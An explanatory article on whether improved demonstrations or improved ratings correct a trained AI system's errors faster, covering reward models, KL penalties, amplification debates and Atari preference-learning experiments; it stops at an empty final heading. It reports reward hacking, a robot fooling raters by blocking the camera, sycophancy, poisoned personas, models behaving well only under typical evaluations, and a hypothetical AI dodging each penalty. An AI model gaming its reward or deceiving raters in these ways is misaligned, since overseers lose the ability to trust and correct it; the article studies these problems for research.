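# Whether better demonstrations or better ratings correct an AI system's errors faster

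## How a correction reaches a trained system

A large language model is first trained to predict text. At that stage, it may follow a question about the capital of France with one about the capital of Germany instead of an answer, an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers therefore train the model further, mainly with two methods. *Demonstration training*, usually called imitation learning or, for language models, supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the model until it tends to reproduce examples of good behaviour. *Rating training* has a judge score the model's own outputs and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

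Many systems go through both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is first fine-tuned on ideal responses written by humans or existing models, then trained with reinforcement learning on reward signals from several sources. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

Demonstrations and ratings both pass on the judgment of an *overseer*, which may be a person, a team or another AI system. Overseers make mistakes, such as writing examples that flatter the reader or giving long answers high marks because they look thorough. When overseers notice a mistake and improve, the trained model keeps the habits it learned from the old examples or ratings until further training changes them. Whether new demonstrations or new ratings change those habits faster depends on how each one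 reaches the model and on how speed is measured.

### Correcting the demonstrations

The model under training is a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible answer y to a prompt x. Demonstration training adjusts the policy to minimise the average of −log π(y|x) over a set of examples, which raises the probability of the answers in those examples. The *demonstrator* is the person or stronger model that produced the answers. Lambert shows that, for a fixed demonstrator, this procedure amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the demonstrator's probabilities and the policy's. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero only when the two are identical. The procedure does not distinguish the demonstrator's mistakes from the demonstrator's skill, so a perfect copy of a demonstrator who flatters in three answers out of ten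 will also flatter in three out of ten.

To correct such a model, somebody has to find the error and, if possible, the examples it came from. Somebody who can do the task properly then produces better examples. The developer deletes the old ones, rewrites them, or adds enough new ones to outweigh them, and trains again. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) describes a version of this for a language model that uses software tools. Its developers trained a preliminary model and used it to identify the decisions where failed attempts tended to go wrong. They generated similar situations, obtained corrected actions for them, and mixed these into the rest of the examples. They then trained the final model on the whole collection, starting from the pretrained checkpoint, which had only learned to predict text, rather than from the preliminary model.

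Better examples are hard to produce because the demonstrator must be able to do the task, and because a model trained to copy a demonstrator tends to stay near the demonstrator's level. The demonstrator is now often a stronger model instead of a person. Lambert judges that these models write better answers than most people can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

### Correcting the ratings

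In rating training, the overseer has to recognise a good answer but not write one. According to Lambert, a core intuition behind the method is that both people and AI models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The score may come directly from a *rater*, who looks at the outputs, or from a *grader*, an automatic check such as a suite of software tests. Open-ended tasks usually have no such check, and reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people can supply. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgments and train a *reward model* to predict the score that raters would give to any output.

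Raters mostly compare answers instead of marking them. To turn comparisons into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Every answer has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Training adjusts the reward model so that, under the formula, its scores make the choices raters made as probable as possible.

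When somebody finds an error, the overseer changes whatever produced the faulty score. The overseer may collect new comparisons from better-instructed raters and refit the reward model to them, or may rewrite a few lines of a grader. A change aimed at one known fault is a *patch*. Developers check that the patched reward model or grader scores the known bad outputs lower, and then run reinforcement learning again. One pass through the cycle (new oversight, updated training material, another training run) is a *round*, and the demonstration path has rounds too. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) gives the rating version as an algorithm. In each round, the latest policy writes two answers to each prompt in a set, a judge labels the better one, the reward model learns from the labels, and the policy trains against the reward model.

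There is a complication. The reward model has learned from the outputs of an earlier policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so that after a while the reward model is scoring outputs unlike any it has learned from, and there its scores can be badly wrong. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually the model as it stood after demonstration training. The quantity to maximise becomes

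$$\text{average score} \;-\; \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where β sets the price of distance. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference, and a small one lets it go wherever the score is high.

The penalty limits this problem but doesn't remove it. An output that scores highly without being good is an *exploit*, and learning to produce exploits is *reward hacking*. *Overoptimisation* is the stage of training at which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model as a counsellor for 200 steps against a reward model that had learned clinical psychologists' preferences. The score kept rising, but quality on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the last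 step. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel experiment on creative writing, almost every story at the end of training contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

In this case, Lambert explains, the policy gets better at earning the score on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score was never quite the right target. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones.

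### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot's answers are 70% careful, 29% flattering and 1% padded, meaning long and repetitive in a way that looks thorough. Its reward model wrongly favors both flattery and padding, scoring careful answers 0, flattering ones 2 and padded ones 4. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, these scores imply that a rater would choose a flattering answer over a careful one 88% of the time.

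*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) sets out the standard result that, with a KL penalty, the best achievable policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(score/β). With β = 1, this multiplies the careful share of 0.70 by 1, the flattering share of 0.29 by about 7.4, and the padded share of 0.01 by about 54.6. Dividing each result by the total gives the second row of this table.

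| Scores for careful, flattering, padded | Careful | Flattering | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rating training | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| 0, 2, 4 (both faults present) | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 0, 0, 4 (flattery patched) | 46% | 19% | 36% |
| 0, 0, 0 (both patched) | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| 2, 0, 0 (careful answers preferred) | 95% | 5% | 0.2% |

The developers notice the flattery, since it now makes up almost two thirds of the answers, and change its score to 0. Flattery falls to 19%, but padding more than doubles, from 16% to 36%, although nobody changed its score. The probability that flattery lost had to shift to other kinds of answers, and the reward model still gave padding a favourable score. If the developers measure only flattery, they will miss the increase in padding and the patch will look like a success.

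Rescoring padding to 0 as well restores the original shares, and flattery rises back to 29%, because a judge that gives every answer the same score provides no training signal. Flattery falls below its starting share only if the judge scores careful answers higher than the others, and a lead of 2 is enough to bring it down to about 5%. A patch may remove a false reward without adding a correct one.

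The results depend heavily on the size of β, and also on the starting policy. With the original faulty scores and β at 0.5, padded answers rise from 1% of the output to 64%. With β at 2 they stay under 5%, though flattery still makes up half the output. The table assumes that each round restarts from the original policy. If the developers instead apply the flattery patch to the policy that has already gone wrong, and measure the KL penalty from that policy, padding reaches 91%.

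Now suppose that the same chatbot learned from 1,000 demonstrations, 29% of them flattering. If it copies them faithfully, it flatters 29% of the time. The developers find a better demonstrator, who flatters 5% of the time, and add 250 new examples. The mixture contains about 302 flattering examples in 1,250, so the rate drops only to about 24%. Getting it to 10% would take 3,800 new examples. Training on the new examples alone lowers the rate to 5% at once, provided that 250 examples are enough to teach everything else the model needs.

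Old data also slows correction through ratings. Suppose raters preferred flattery to careful answers in 88% of 1,000 old comparisons, and better raters prefer it in 5% of 250 new ones. A reward model fitted to all 1,250 still scores flattery about 0.9 above careful answers, down from 2. A grader doesn't have this problem, because the new rule replaces the old one.

Real models follow the demonstration arithmetic only loosely. The results in *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) come fairly close to it. A model deliberately trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned (broadly, harmful) answers 28.5% of the time. Correcting a quarter of the bad examples lowered the rate to 19.5%, and correcting half lowered it to 14.1%. Deleting the same examples left it between 26.3% and 28.4%, so the improvement seems to have come from the correct content. Correct answers to different medical prompts achieved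 much of the same effect.

A correction sometimes has a much larger effect than its share of the data would suggest. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), further training on a small number of correct answers suppressed misbehaviour that had spread from training on insecure computer code, though the paper limits that conclusion to this one type of fault. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), however, the unwanted persona planted by 600 poisoned examples became more frequent when clean examples were added. With the total number of examples and training steps held equal, a model trained with 100 poisoned examples showed the persona on 7.7% of the test prompts, compared with 77.3% for a model trained with 600. Adding good demonstrations to outweigh bad ones is therefore unreliable, and rewriting or replacing the bad ones looks like the better option where the developer can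 find them.

### What "faster" can mean

The obvious measure of speed is human hours per correction. Ratings are reputed to take fewer hours than demonstrations, and the older evidence supports this. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), people needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, then 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 minutes to compare two. When they made three comparisons per reading, each comparison took 2.3 minutes in total, against 6.5 for a demonstration. But a written summary may convey thousands of bits of information, while a comparison conveys less than one.

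The speed advantage of ratings shrinks with longer answers. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) found that annotators took 419 seconds just to choose between two long answers, probably because they had to read both carefully. In *onPanda* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues timed three annotators on 21 image-description prompts. Editing an answer until it was good enough to serve as a demonstration took a median of 681 seconds, and ranking four answers took 336. The means were much closer, at 711 and 684, because a few hard prompts made ranking very slow. Ranking yielded an acceptable answer on only 11 of the 21 prompts, whereas editing always yielded one. The developers' own tool, in which the annotator fixes the first wrong word and lets the model continue from there, had a median of 330 seconds and a mean of 516. The study is tiny, but it suggests that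 the time needed for a demonstration depends heavily on how much of it the human has to write.

At the mean editing time, the 250 new demonstrations in the invented example would take about 49 hours, and the 3,800 needed to dilute flattery to 10% would take about 750 hours. A grader rule has to be rewritten only once, and the new version then applies to every output.

Whether annotators' time is better spent on demonstrations or comparisons also depends on how much time is available. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, ran more than 1,000 training runs on four tasks, with between 100 and 20,000 examples. Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone did best. With more examples, the best mixtures were mostly comparisons, e.g. three for every demonstration. The models were learning a task rather than recovering from a fault, and the comparisons adjusted the policy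 directly, so there was no reward model for it to exploit during training. Still, a correction is usually a small batch of data, the condition under which demonstrations did better in this study.

How long a correction takes also depends on the number of training rounds. The invented reward model needed two patches, and before training on ratings, a sample of 100 answers had a better than one-in-three chance of containing no padding. An exploit that rare becomes noticeable only after reinforcement learning has amplified it. A developer may therefore have to finish one round to learn what the next must fix, so the repair can be slow even if each round takes little work.

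Much of the time between discovering an error and repairing it is spent waiting. Lambert describes a typical contract for human comparisons as weekly deliveries over about six weeks, with the hope that the model is visibly better by the fourth or fifth week. The comparisons should cover outputs of the current model or a closely related one, so teams cannot collect them long in advance. Human-written demonstrations don't have that restriction, and there is less time pressure in buying them. A developer in a hurry may use neither comparisons nor demonstrations. When an update made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering in April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night, and began on Monday to restore the previous version, which took around 24 hours. These steps gave users relief within days without retraining the model.

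The error that remains after a correction may matter more than how quickly the correction was made. Reducing flattery from 29% to 24% in an afternoon is fast but nearly useless, and those figures are only as reliable as the test that produced them. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mixture of bad and harmless data that behaved well under typical evaluations but misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from the bad data.

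Developers also need to track recurrence alongside these four measures, because a fix that fails a month later shouldn't count as fast. The old fault may return, as flattery did in the invented example once the developers patched padding, or a new one may replace it. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model with about 15,000 extra comparisons aimed at the exploits they had found, but the policy also hacked the retrained model, mostly in different ways.

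## Copying a strengthened overseer or being scored by one

The flattering chatbot could improve because there was somebody who flattered less. On harder tasks, people may be unable to write the right answer, or even recognise it reliably. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed *amplification*, which strengthens the overseer by giving a human several AI assistants. A new model then learns from the human and the assistants together, either by copying their answers or by giving answers they approve of. Christiano moved towards approval, while Evan Hubinger and Wei Dai, who also write on AI alignment, thought copying looked safer. Both versions use the same overseer, so they disagree only about how to train the new model.

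### How amplification works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a human expert H and a model X that at first answers at random. Four processes run side by side:

1. H takes a question, such as what the largest risks are in a hundred-page design document, and breaks it into subquestions. Copies of X answer those, and H combines the results into a full answer.
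2. A second model, H′, studies records of this work and learns to predict which subquestions H asks and how H combines the answers.
3. H′ stands in for H and, with X's help, answers many more questions.
4. X trains on these answers until it can give them in one step, without the breakdown.

At first, X can't help H, and H can answer only easy questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X for the easy parts of slightly harder questions, and X learns to copy those answers too. X keeps learning from the pair, which remains slightly more capable than X alone.

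The researchers tried the scheme on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the human. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, with about twice the computation per question. Direct training took tens of millions of examples, whereas amplification needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to break a question down. The experiment didn't test corrections, but if that ratio held elsewhere, overseers could repair a mistake by fixing the breakdown instead of replacing millions of answers. A repair would presumably take several rounds, since X has to relearn the simple answers before the answers built on them improve.

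The scheme also assumes that the parts of a question are easier to judge than the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a possible counterexample from safety research. Experts may disagree about how much evidence a given experiment provides about whether a model is secretly working against its developers, even though that question looks small. It is not yet known whether most such subquestions are easier to judge than the main one.

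In the experiment, X copied the strengthened overseer. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version imitative amplification. In the approval version, the human and the assistants score X's answer, and X trains to raise the score. Christiano and his co-authors suspected that many important applications would need a learned reward of this kind.

### The case against copying

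Christiano begins *Against mimicry*, an essay on the wiki Arbital, by explaining that a copying system is attractive because it "never does anything you wouldn't do". If the user wouldn't plot to take over the world, neither would a faithful copy. But a machine may be better than a person at many things and still be unable to copy that person exactly.

His example is a robot learning to stack blocks from a human who stacks them in about three seconds on 95% of attempts and knocks the pile over on the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over just as the human does. Demonstration training gives it no credit for stacking slowly, because the human never does that. The collapse is the only human outcome the robot can reproduce, so it scores best by failing every time.

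The example depends on how similarity is measured. A measure that counted a slow success as close to a fast one would favour the useful robot. Somebody could probably write such a measure for movements, but for written answers to difficult questions it would have to detect when two different texts are equally good, which already requires judging their quality.

Christiano later explained that he mainly had amplified overseers in mind. Each round of amplification makes the overseer, a human working with assistants, more capable, but the model's size is fixed, so at some point it can no longer copy the overseer. It might still produce useful work that the overseer could recognise as good. Improving the demonstrator may therefore fail to correct the model's errors, and a failed attempt to copy the stronger demonstrator could be worse than the model's earlier copy of a weaker one.

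In *Imitation and justification*, Christiano suggests having demonstrators explain their choices. If a Go program copies both moves and reasons, its explanation might reveal that it wrongly treats a group of stones as dead, so the teacher knows what to correct. Christiano concedes that imitating a person may still be harder than solving the problem.

### The case against scoring

Hubinger compared what each method would produce if training were perfect. Perfectly copying a human who consults the model would produce the equivalent of a human consulting another human, who consults another, and so on. The people in this imaginary tree might make mistakes, but we can reason about them and give them careful instructions. Perfect training for approval would produce a tree in which humans alternate with models, each selected for answers that the people consulting it would approve of. Hubinger considered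 this tree unsafe because people can be persuaded to approve bad answers. He granted that copying might produce less capable systems. One compromise he mentioned was to train a copy first and then use it as the judge.

Dai objects that if the evaluator has a security hole, reinforcement learning with enough computation will eventually find a way to exploit it and reinforce that behavior. He suspected that earlier successes with learned rewards in games and simulated robots were partly due to limited computing power. The counselling model that learned to open its replies with "Okay" is a small example of such exploitation.

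Copying a human doesn't itself involve searching for high-scoring answers, but a system can learn to search this way from the human it copies. If the human solves a problem by generating a thousand candidates and picking the most convincing, a good copy will do the same.

### Three replies from Christiano

Christiano answered that developers have to close the security holes anyway. Searching through many actions for the one with the highest score is an effective way to solve problems, and he expected competitive systems to need it once deployed, however they were trained. Dai replied that an overseer who runs a search can adapt it to the situation, for instance by testing fewer candidates where a mistake would be dangerous, whereas a training algorithm follows rules its designer fixed in advance.

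How much damage a search does depends on the kind of flaw in the judge. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulates a judge whose scores correlate at only 0.5 with true quality. Picking the best of 4,096 candidates with this judge still gives half the improvement of a perfect judge, so imprecision alone wastes effort but doesn't make the search harmful. A flaw that a policy can learn to exploit repeatedly is worse, and the paper argues that human raters, reward models and AI judges all have such flaws under enough pressure. Christiano seems right that these flaws need fixing eventually. But developers can put off much of that work if the system copies the overseer, whereas if it trains on the overseer's ratings, an exploitable flaw can spoil the first run.

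He also suggested keeping the trained policy close to one that tries to imitate, with the KL penalty described earlier. The formula from the chatbot example shows how sensitive the result is to β. If an exploit has a one-in-a-million chance under the imitating policy and scores 10 points above everything else, training raises it to about 2% of the output with β at 1, and to 99.8% with β at 0.5. The penalty also has the same effect on a brilliant, unusual answer as on an exploit with the same score and starting probability. In the block-stacking case, the penalty is counterproductive because it keeps the trained policy close to the imitating policy, which is the robot that always fails.

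*Mimicry and meeting halfway* is devoted to the third suggestion. A human, Hugh, and an AI system, Arthur, both attempt a task. A second AI system, Eva, sees the results and guesses who produced each. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, and Hugh tries to pass for Arthur but must still complete the task properly. Nobody is rewarded for results in the outside world, so there is less pressure to produce answers that merely look impressive.

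This does repair the block-stacking example, because Hugh slows down to ten seconds and the robot can copy him. But Arthur can learn only behaviour that he and Hugh can both produce without Eva being able to tell them apart. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the method teaches no movement at all. Correcting errors this way keeps the main burden of demonstrations, which is that Hugh has to perform the task, and he must also find out which of his habits let Eva tell him from Arthur. Christiano himself calls the procedure labour-intensive. The essay reports no experiment.

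Christiano called the last two ideas "tricky but maybe helpful". He mainly hoped to combine many copies of the overseer into a system with fewer weaknesses than any one copy, though he noted that this would remove the weaknesses that came from the human but not those that training introduced.

### Is judging easier than doing?

The approval version can correct errors faster only if the overseer can judge work it couldn't do itself. *The Future of Facts* (2026) lists several general reasons to expect that it can. People find it easier to pick a name from a list than to recall it, and checking a solution often takes less computation than finding one. Language models can also prefer a stronger model's answers to their own without being able to match them.

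Early experiments with AI help were encouraging. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries, some of which contained a deliberately hidden flaw. Half of the reviewers saw eight criticisms written by a model. These reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those working alone, and took only slightly longer. But the models could often detect a bad answer without being able to explain what was wrong with it, and the gap between these two abilities did not clearly shrink in larger models.

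In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a code critic, CriticGPT, largely on programs into which contractors had inserted bugs, so that raters knew what a good critique should mention. Judging was clearly slow here, as contractors reviewing code without help took a median of around 50 minutes per example, and they caught far fewer inserted bugs than the critic did. The researchers also ran the critic over ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked as flawless. Where it reported a problem, reviewers who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second raters without critiques marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of that difference must come from selection, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, though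 teams of humans and critics did so less.

Results since then depend heavily on who is judging and what help they get. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was right most of the time but not always. Neither of the two simple kinds of help the team tested improved accuracy overall. In one study, online research made people more confident in the model's answers, even wrong ones. The team also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results and concluded that its participants had probably known things the model didn't, an advantage that fades as models learn more.

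In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check 1,918 sentences written by AI. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and an AI rater 87.7%. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when groups of people judged the 280 sentences on which the AI rater was least confident, and to 91.3% when those people also saw the AI's search results and quotations. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made people follow it when it was wrong. Once the raters had practice, the search results and quotations no longer helped them, and the full analysis, with the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Assistance can therefore improve an overseer only temporarily, or cause new errors.

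In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for a set of experiments on unfamiliar technologies. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser brought no gain. Guessing between two statements gives 50%, so debate took people from below chance to slightly above it. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

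Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They gave a weak AI judge a solution to a programming or logic problem, with or without a critic. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The judges then accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This matters because each accepted error teaches the policy to repeat it. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit. Five pairings is a small sample, but a developer could test for both conditions before paying for a new round of ratings.

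Better judging also has to produce a better policy. McAleese and colleagues assumed that it would, because testing this was too expensive. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking, compared with ordinary training on AI ratings. They also cite a study in which debaters learned to exploit a weak judge even as accuracy in mathematics rose.

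*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that AI help made people checking court filings about 26% faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's automated code reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. When they gave it less computation, it lost accuracy faster on code written by the same underlying model than on human code. Their test included only bugs that somebody had already found, so it probably overstates the share of serious bugs the reviewer catches.

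Two further papers describe where judging gets hard. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked leading models to compare two research designs that differed by one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws and tended to reward detail and conventional practice even where these contained the flaw. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that the advantage of checking an answer over producing one doesn't extend to writing a grader. A reader can recognize an acceptable answer on seeing it, but someone writing a grader must think of every acceptable answer beforehand, and the grader will reject any they omit. So noticing a bad output may be quick while repairing the grader is slow, because writing a grader is closer to producing answers than to checking them.

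### When a copy beats its demonstrators

The case for scoring also assumes that a copy can't outdo the person it copies. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this. Let k experts each supply an equal share of the examples. A perfect learner reproduces their average behaviour, so its expected quality R is the average of theirs:

$$R(\text{copy}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

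An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the copy is at best as good as the best expert.

The proof assumes that the model chooses each output as often as the experts did. Developers can instead lower the sampling *temperature*, which makes the model favour its most probable output. Suppose the experts find the best move in every chess position 40% of the time and otherwise make varied mistakes, none of them more than 10% of the time. A faithful copy also finds the best move 40% of the time, but a copy that always plays its most probable move finds it every time, because the best move is the experts' most common choice.

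Zhang and colleagues saw this in real games. They trained one model on games by players rated up to 1000 and another on games by players rated up to 1300, and both played at about 1500 when sampled at very low temperature. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players, apparently because its data were less varied. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that this kind of gain requires the experts' errors to be uncorrelated.

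Lowering the temperature of a model that copies a demonstrator can correct errors very quickly if the errors are random. Suppose the demonstrator flatters at random in three out of ten replies, whatever the prompt. Most replies are still careful, so a lower temperature removes most of the flattery without new examples. But if the demonstrator always flatters people who share their poems, flattery is the most common reply to those prompts, and a lower temperature makes the model flatter more consistently.

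Other exceptions improve the demonstrations. *EnsemW2S* (2024) combines several weak models, one word fragment at a time, into a better teacher for a stronger model. In amplification, the model similarly copies a team more capable than itself in each round. Training on ratings also has a ceiling, which *Proof-Carrying Cognition* describes as the judge's ability to tell good from bad. Ratings therefore have an advantage only to the extent that the overseer can recognise better work than the best available demonstrator can produce. That gap may be wide or almost nonexistent, depending on the task.

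### The nearest unblocked strategy

Even an overseer who recognises every error after seeing it may need many rounds of correction to stop the errors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, explained why in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, on Arbital. His imaginary AI has the goal of making people happy. It starts with jokes and household help, but as it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it turns to cocaine. When they forbid it to administer drugs, it considers paying humans to do so, then advertising heroin.

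In each round i, the system finds the best available option under its current goal Uᵢ. The programmers dislike the result and add a penalty Pᵢ, so the next goal is Uᵢ + Pᵢ. The new goal still contains whatever made the penalized option attractive. Once the system can consider more options, the one it chooses next is likely to resemble the old one and fall just outside what the penalty covers.

Yudkowsky lists three preconditions: the system must be searching for whatever meets its goal, there must be too many similar options for anyone to list, and the goal must fail to capture everything people care about. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can forbid a square and check every alternative. With drugs or persuasive arguments, nobody can check every alternative, and no number of patches is certain to be enough. He would rather have systems choose from approved kinds of action than from everything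 not yet forbidden, which is closer to teaching by demonstration.

Christiano replied that a design which maximises a simple goal and adds penalties "looks totally doomed", so he didn't expect sensible developers to build one. His own proposal replaces the list of penalties with an overseer's judgment, and an overseer who understands what is wrong with heroin doesn't need a separate rule for cocaine. Yudkowsky expected that systems trained for approval would also end up maximising something. *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explores whether a system could learn what earlier patches have in common, so that each patch covers more than the case it was written for.

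Training on ratings often meets the preconditions in a milder form. In Baldo and colleagues' experiment, however, the padding that replaced flattery and the exploits that came later only partly fit the prediction, because most did not closely resemble earlier exploits. The next exploit to emerge from training is the option with the highest remaining score given its initial probability, and it may look nothing like the one the developers just blocked. Searching only for exploits similar to the last one could therefore miss the next.

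## Atari agents taught by demonstrations, by comparisons and by both

The people in that debate had few experiments to draw on. In two early ones, from 2017 and 2018, researchers trained *agents* (programs that act in a game or simulation) to play Atari video games. Both experiments are now dated, because the agents were small neural networks and chatbots trained on human ratings came years later. But in the second, the researchers trained the same kind of agent on demonstrations, ratings or both, which few studies have done since. Atari games also keep score, so the researchers could hide the score from the agent, train it on somebody's judgments, and then use the score to measure how well it played.

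### Comparing clips during training

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds. The contractors had to "select the one in which better things happen", ignoring how the agent had got into its situation. They could also declare a tie or say they couldn't tell. Before judging an Atari game, they played it for five minutes. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

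The agent trained, raters compared clips, and the reward model learned from their comparisons, all at the same time. The reward model used the Bradley–Terry formula, scoring each clip by the sum of the rewards it predicted for each moment. For Atari games, it trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new judgments kept enough weight. Raters who changed their minds about what counted as good play could replace all 3,000 in about four hours, at five seconds per comparison.

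The method also worked for behaviour that nobody could easily demonstrate. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a reward formula that the team spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant backflip.

### What happened when the comparisons stopped

In one variant, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start and didn't update the reward model after training on them. The Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. Careless raters can't have caused this, because a program made every comparison in this test using the true score. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, attribute the failure to the problem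 described earlier, in which the agent reaches situations unlike any in the comparisons and the reward model overrates some of them.

Continued feedback helps only if raters can see what is wrong. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead fooled raters by placing its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. More comparisons of the same kind would presumably have reinforced this behavior. The team added thick white lines to the picture so that raters could judge depth. This corrected the error by improving the ratings, without anyone having to demonstrate a proper grasp.

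### Nine games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used recordings of an expert game tester, who had played each of nine games between three and nine times. They compared four ways of training:

- Some agents only imitated the recordings.
- Others learned only from comparisons.
- A third group imitated the recordings first and then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons. Throughout this training, an extra term kept pulling them towards the demonstrator's moves.
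- The fourth group had the same training plus automatic comparisons, which always preferred a clip of the demonstrator to a clip of the agent's early play.

Every agent that used comparisons got 1,133, 1,700, 3,400 or 6,800 of them, not counting the automatic ones.

With only about 1,000 comparisons, agents taught by both demonstrations and comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Elsewhere the paper counts eight, and says that the advantage held under every condition in six. Adding a few ratings to demonstrations improved results considerably, but this doesn't show that ratings could replace demonstrations. The table gives approximate average scores for the agents with 6,800 comparisons, and the last column is for the fourth group.

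| Game | Demonstrator | Comparisons alone | Both, with automatic comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | not given | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
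| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Demonstrations helped most in games that require a lot of exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that starts by moving at random almost never earns points, so a rater mostly has to choose between two clips in which nothing useful happens. Demonstrations show the agent where the points are. In Q*bert, agents with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than agents with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

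Demonstrations hurt the agents in Enduro, a driving game, because the demonstrator was not very good at it and training pushed the agents to imitate the demonstrator's moves. When the researchers gradually removed the pressure to imitate, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Pong, the demonstrator lost by eight points on average, but the trained agents won by 19. A judge who could recognise better play than the demonstrator's was clearly useful in Enduro and Pong, the only games in which Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman results. In most of the others, the agents remained far below the demonstrator, so it hardly mattered that a perfect copy could do no better than the demonstrator.

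Adding ratings can harm a system that already imitates well. In the game Private Eye, ordinary comparisons seriously damaged the agent's performance, and only the automatic comparisons with the demonstrator's play prevented this.

### The human hours behind the scores

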